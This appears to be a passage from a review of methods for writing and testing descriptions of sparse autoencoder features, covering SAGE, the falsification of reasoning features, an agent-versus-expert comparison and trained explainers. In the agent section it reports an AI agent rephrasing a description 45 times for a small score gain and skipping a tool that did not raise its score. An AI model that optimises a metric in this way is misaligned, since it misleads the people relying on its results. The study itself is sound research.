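Feature absorption is one known cause of such gaps. If an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training for sparsity can leave the mathematics feature inactive on algebra, because the algebra feature already covers it. "Mathematics" would then be a natural description, but it would have an exception that can't be seen in the snippets that activate the feature. Sensitivity also fell on average as SAEs got wider.

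Comparing the two kinds of generated text helps locate a fault. If nine of ten texts written from the snippets activate a feature but only one of ten written from its description does, the description misses the pattern. If both counts are low, rewriting the description probably won't help. In preliminary trials, Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the prompt alongside the snippets, and the resulting texts were less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they suspect that some descriptions were too general. A vague description can apparently be worse than none, at least when the writer already has the snippets.

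### One vague description, tested and revised

In an invented example, an explainer describes a feature as "nouns and function words in formal or official contexts". The feature's snippets include "The closing date for applications has moved to 14 March" and "Suppliers may now submit bids until noon on Friday instead of Wednesday".

Before anyone can test the description, it has to specify which texts should activate the feature and which should not. For example, it could be restated as the claim that the feature is active in all official notices and only in formal text. Each half of this claim needs different test texts. To test "all", a language model writes ten new official notices on subjects such as parking and fire drills. None of them activates the feature. To test "only", the model rewrites five of the snippets informally while keeping their content, as in "heads up, they've moved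 the application deadline to 14 March". All five still activate the feature. Both halves of the claim have failed, so the description should be rejected.

Whatever the informal versions kept from the originals could be the pattern. The candidates are dates, deadlines and deadline extensions. To distinguish between them, the next texts should contain some of these but not others.

| Test text | "Dates" predicts | "Deadlines" predicts | "Deadline extensions" predicts | Observed |
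|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The library opens on 14 March." | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| "Applications must arrive by 14 March." | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| "The deadline has moved from 1 March to 14 March." | active | active | active | active |
| "The deadline has moved from 14 March to 1 March." | active | active | inactive | active |
| "The concert has moved from 1 March to 14 March." | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |

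"Dates" leads to three wrong predictions, and the other two candidates lead to one each. The fourth text, where the deadline moves earlier, is the informative one. If the snippets all happened to be about extensions, they would not include such a case. "Deadlines that have moved, earlier or later" fits all five results.

That agreement is weak evidence because the researcher chose the wording after seeing the results, so the new description has to be tested on new texts. Suppose a different language model writes 20 texts that fit the description and 20 that just miss it, such as ones about fixed deadlines or rescheduled events. The feature is active on 17 of the first 20 and one of the others. With only 20 texts, the true share of fitting texts that activate the feature could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The three fitting texts that didn't activate it all mention an extension without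 giving the new date, as in "my tutor gave me an extension". The researcher adds "with the new date given" to the description and tests it on another 20 texts, of which 19 activate the feature.

The researcher still has to check for triggers that the description leaves out, because text written from the description can't reveal them. She takes 50 activating snippets that weren't used in the earlier steps, sampled from the whole activation range, and finds that 44 fit the description. The other six are weak activations with nothing obvious in common, so the description can now go into the database. If only 20 of the 50 had fitted, the description would have needed a second part or a stated limit. If no candidate had predicted the results, it would have been better to withdraw the description and leave the label empty.

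### Language models that run the experiments

Nobody could test and revise descriptions by hand for 131,000 features. Ma and colleagues, who proposed choosing negative sentences by similarity, also built an explainer that revises its own descriptions. It searches a tree of possible descriptions, refining them step by step. Each description consists of separate components instead of one free-form phrase. They report that both changes improve the descriptions. Separate components suit a feature with several unrelated triggers because the explainer can revise one without changing the others.

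SAGE, which Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, introduced, is closer to the example about deadlines. GPT-5 reads the ten snippets that most strongly activate a feature and proposes four competing descriptions. For each one, it writes a test text that should activate the feature, and SAGE measures the activation. GPT-5 then makes one of four decisions:

- It accepts the description if the activation is strong, as predicted.
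- It rejects the description after repeated failures.
- It refines the description if the prediction was partly right.
- If the result contradicts the prediction, it can keep the description for the moment and write a different text to find out why. The paper calls this "refute".

The loop ends when GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every description, or after a maximum number of turns. GPT-5 then combines the accepted descriptions into a final one, which can have several parts if the feature has several triggers.

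Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features, ten chosen at random from each of four layers in three models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same snippets. Generative accuracy, the share of texts written from a description that activate the feature, was higher for SAGE in all 12 layers, averaging 0.59 against 0.30 for Neuronpedia. The difference was smaller for predictive accuracy, which measures how well a description predicts activations on unseen text. SAGE scored 0.71 and Neuronpedia 0.64.

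The smaller gain, in predictive accuracy, is the more independent evidence, because SAGE keeps a description when text written from it activates the feature, which is nearly what generative accuracy measures. This standard also favours narrow descriptions. For a feature active on both "don't stop" and "can't stop", a description that mentioned only "don't stop" would get a perfect generative accuracy while missing many of the activations. Such omissions should lower predictive accuracy. It rose slightly instead, which suggests that SAGE's descriptions didn't become precise merely by leaving triggers out, although ten features per layer is a small sample.

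Two of the published cases show how a test can change what a description covers. Neuronpedia described a feature in the model Qwen3 4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". A feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to locks in program code, which stop two processes from using the same data at once. The sentence "He turned the lock on the door" didn't activate it, so SAGE added to the description that ordinary uses of "lock" and "unlock" have no effect.

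### "Reasoning" features and the word "wait"

Tests like these matter most for descriptions that make large claims. To find SAE features that represent reasoning, several research teams have compared text in which a model works through a problem with text in which it doesn't, and looked for features that are much more active on the first kind. But that text also contains many words like "wait", "let" and "therefore", so a feature that responds only to "wait" would also be more active on it.

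In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these possibilities. They define a genuine reasoning feature as one that is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

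They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each one, they took the 100 features with the largest difference between the two kinds of text, measured by Cohen's d:

d = (mean activation on reasoning text − mean activation on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The researchers then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into text without reasoning. Some versions put three tokens at the start, some scattered them through the text or replaced existing words, and some inserted short phrases. They computed d again, this time between the text with and without the insertion, and classified each feature by its strongest response. They called a feature "token-driven" if d was 0.8 or more, conventionally a large effect, and context-dependent if d stayed below 0.2 or the difference wasn't statistically significant.

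Between 45% and 90% of the features became active after such insertions, depending on the combination. For context-dependent features, a language model proposed what the feature might detect and wrote counterexamples. Some counterexamples were texts without reasoning that activated the feature, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay". Others were rewordings of real reasoning that did not activate it. None of the features the researchers examined met all three conditions. Amplifying the highest-ranked features changed the models' benchmark results little and sometimes made them slightly worse.

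A simplified mathematical model suggests why SAEs might prefer cue words. Suppose an activation on reasoning text has a fixed part that comes from a cue word and lies along one direction, and a variable part that depends on the phrasing and spreads over many other directions. Write hᵢ for the activation along direction i. If the directions are at right angles, an SAE that pays a penalty λ for using its units would choose the numbers zᵢ that minimise

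Σ (hᵢ − zᵢ)² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The solution moves each hᵢ towards zero by λ/2 and sets it to zero if its magnitude is smaller than that. If λ is 0.4 and the cue has size 1, the SAE keeps 0.8 of the cue. If the variable part has the same overall size but is spread evenly over 100 directions, its typical value in each is 0.1. Only values with a magnitude above 0.2 are kept, which happens about 5% of the time, and the SAE keeps only about 1% of the variable part's energy (the sum of its squares). Ma, Liang and colleagues offer this argument as motivation for their experiments, since it leaves out how SAEs learn their directions.

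The insertion test shows that a cue word can be enough to activate a feature, but not that the feature needs the word, because a feature could respond both to "wait" and to reasoning without it. Only the reworded texts test that, and the researchers used them on the features that insertion had failed to explain. Counterexamples written to defeat a description also don't measure how often it fails. A feature could be inactive on a few carefully reworded proofs and still be active on most ordinary reasoning texts.

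Still, the label "reasoning" claims more than the evidence supports for any of these features, while a label like "the word 'wait' at the start of a sentence" would be easy to check. The later version of the paper, published at the ICML conference in 2026, has a question as its title: *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

### Careful descriptions with low scores

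The strongest evidence against all this testing comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne. After their audit of 50 descriptions, they built an agent, a language model that can call tools and choose its next step. It could look up a feature's weaker activations and the tokens it promotes, amplify the feature, and score its own drafts. Its most useful tool tested a draft with texts that should activate the feature, texts that shouldn't, pairs that differ in one element, and texts written to make the description fail. In one case, sentences about music videos showed that a feature was about recorded evidence, not the word "video".

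Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent with Delphi on 27 features from Gemma 2 2B. They also had interpretability experts write descriptions, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and amplify features. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
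| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

The results for the agent and Delphi are too close for 27 features to show which is better, but the agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At those prices, describing the roughly 16,000 features of this one SAE would cost about $6,000 to $28,000, and the money spent on any description that testing didn't improve would be wasted.

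One explanation is that the agent was weak. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, forgot early findings during long runs, and sometimes reached a correct description and then replaced it with a worse one. For one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its description 45 times for a gain of 2% without running more experiments. SAGE did better with the much larger GPT-5. But the agent's weakness doesn't explain why the human experts scored lowest.

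Parkhamchuk and Payne lean towards a second explanation, that the features themselves limit the scores, because no method can describe a feature well if it has no clean pattern. They sorted the features by the share of activation that falls on a single token. The best of the three descriptions averaged 91.6% for features with a share of at least half, and 76.7% for those with less than a tenth. But each of these groups has only five features, and a pattern spread over many tokens may be harder for a language model to describe or recognise. A simple script that tried several ways of writing a description and kept the one with the highest score beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither can have reached the limit set by the features.

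The third explanation is that the scoring method penalises careful descriptions, and individual cases support this. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human description covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, and scored 59%. If a scorer applied both descriptions correctly, the longer one could lose points only on inactive snippets containing "thus far" or "to date", which are rare in random text. Most of the 38-point gap must therefore come from the scorer, also Claude Haiku 4.5, misapplying the longer description.

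The embedding scores fit this explanation, because they don't depend on a scorer following complicated instructions, and the human descriptions were only 1.6 points behind on them. The experts also described some features by their effect on the output, which can't raise a detection or fuzzing score. One expert's description, that a feature anticipates words related to applications, got 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input text got 85.5%. According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, about 15% of the features they looked at are output features, and the agent rarely used its tool for amplifying them because the results didn't raise its score.

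The scoring is the best explanation for the experts' low results, while the agent's weaknesses probably explain part of its failure to improve on Delphi. But the experiment doesn't show that the experts' descriptions were better. One of them, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored well below chance, and the evidence for it is that it held up in the researchers' own manual tests. A stronger scorer could show whether the long descriptions are usable. Generation tests on all three sets of descriptions would show which set has the right boundaries. SAGE's results suggest that this matters, since its advantage was about four times as large on generated text as on prediction.

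### Explainers trained for the task

Running experiments for every feature takes a lot of compute, so two teams have trained explainers to produce better descriptions on the first attempt. Both teams' explainers work from the feature's decoder direction, as in self-explanation, and see no snippets. What they learn depends on the training signal.

*SAEExplainer* trains an explainer model on the results of generation tests. The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes several candidate descriptions for each feature in a new set. A second language model writes texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of those texts. The best candidate becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is usually the highest-scoring candidate that falls short of the best by a set margin, so it often sounds plausible. Direct preference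 optimization (DPO), a standard training method, then makes the explainer more likely to produce the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The researchers repeat the process once with the improved explainer.

They tested it on two layers each of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average across the six layers, 49% of the texts written from its descriptions activated the feature, compared with 27% for Neuronpedia's default labels, which the explainer had trained on, and 43% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate comparison on one layer of Llama, the first round of DPO produced most of the gain, raising generative accuracy by 26 points.

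The paper measures specificity in two ways. The first is the gap between a feature's average activation on high-activating and low-activating samples, which was widest for SAEExplainer in all six layers. The second is the rate of collisions, where features with very different decoder directions have similar descriptions. Among 2,000 features, the collision rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. These results are good evidence that SAEExplainer's descriptions are less generic. But distinct descriptions can still be incorrect, and long, detailed descriptions rarely resemble each other.

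The training signal does not reward a description for covering all of a feature's activations. One feature's description began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", with a generative accuracy of 0. After two rounds, it described the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and the accuracy was 1. The feature may be that specific, or the description may have narrowed to one reliable trigger among several. Checking the description against unseen activating snippets would distinguish these two cases.

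Using the highest activation as the score also rewards descriptions that list many triggers. The description of the feature for the programming language Dart names a library, a file, a class and two other concepts. A text that put nearly all of them in one sentence reached an activation of 136, compared with the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia, 81. The paper presents this as proof that the method goes beyond its training labels. The high activation could equally mean that the test text was unlike anything in a corpus.

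Puri and colleagues had already found a drawback to training on a single score. They examined descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct written by an explainer trained on descriptions with high simulation scores. Many of the neurons had low Purity despite high simulation scores. The tenth of neurons with the best simulation scores had only marginally higher Clarity and Responsiveness than average, and lower Purity. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions, written from snippets with a revised prompt, had slightly lower Clarity but much higher Responsiveness.

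*SAEVerbalizer* trains its explainer only on existing labels. A language model filters Neuronpedia's labels, keeping those that are specific and supported by the snippets, and the explainer learns to reproduce up to 48,000 of them. Descriptions from the best version, built on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of new features that had passed the filter, 56% of those that had passed a stricter one, and 81% of a small set that the SAE's training had prioritised. Without training, the same model's descriptions agreed for less than 3%.

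Specificity therefore comes from the choice of training labels, and the main results don't measure it separately for the new descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that agreement between a description and a label doesn't show that either is correct. A judge could also mark a more precise description as a disagreement. For example, one feature's strongest activations are always on the word "forever". Neuronpedia labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained explainer wrote "forever". For another feature, the explainer wrote "gu- prefix", a kind of spelling pattern that explainers often miss.

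The test sets also contain only features that already had a good label, so they don't measure how the explainer performs on features with vague labels, where a new description would be most useful. A generation test on those features, combined with a check against unseen snippets, would measure how much of a description is right and how much it leaves out.
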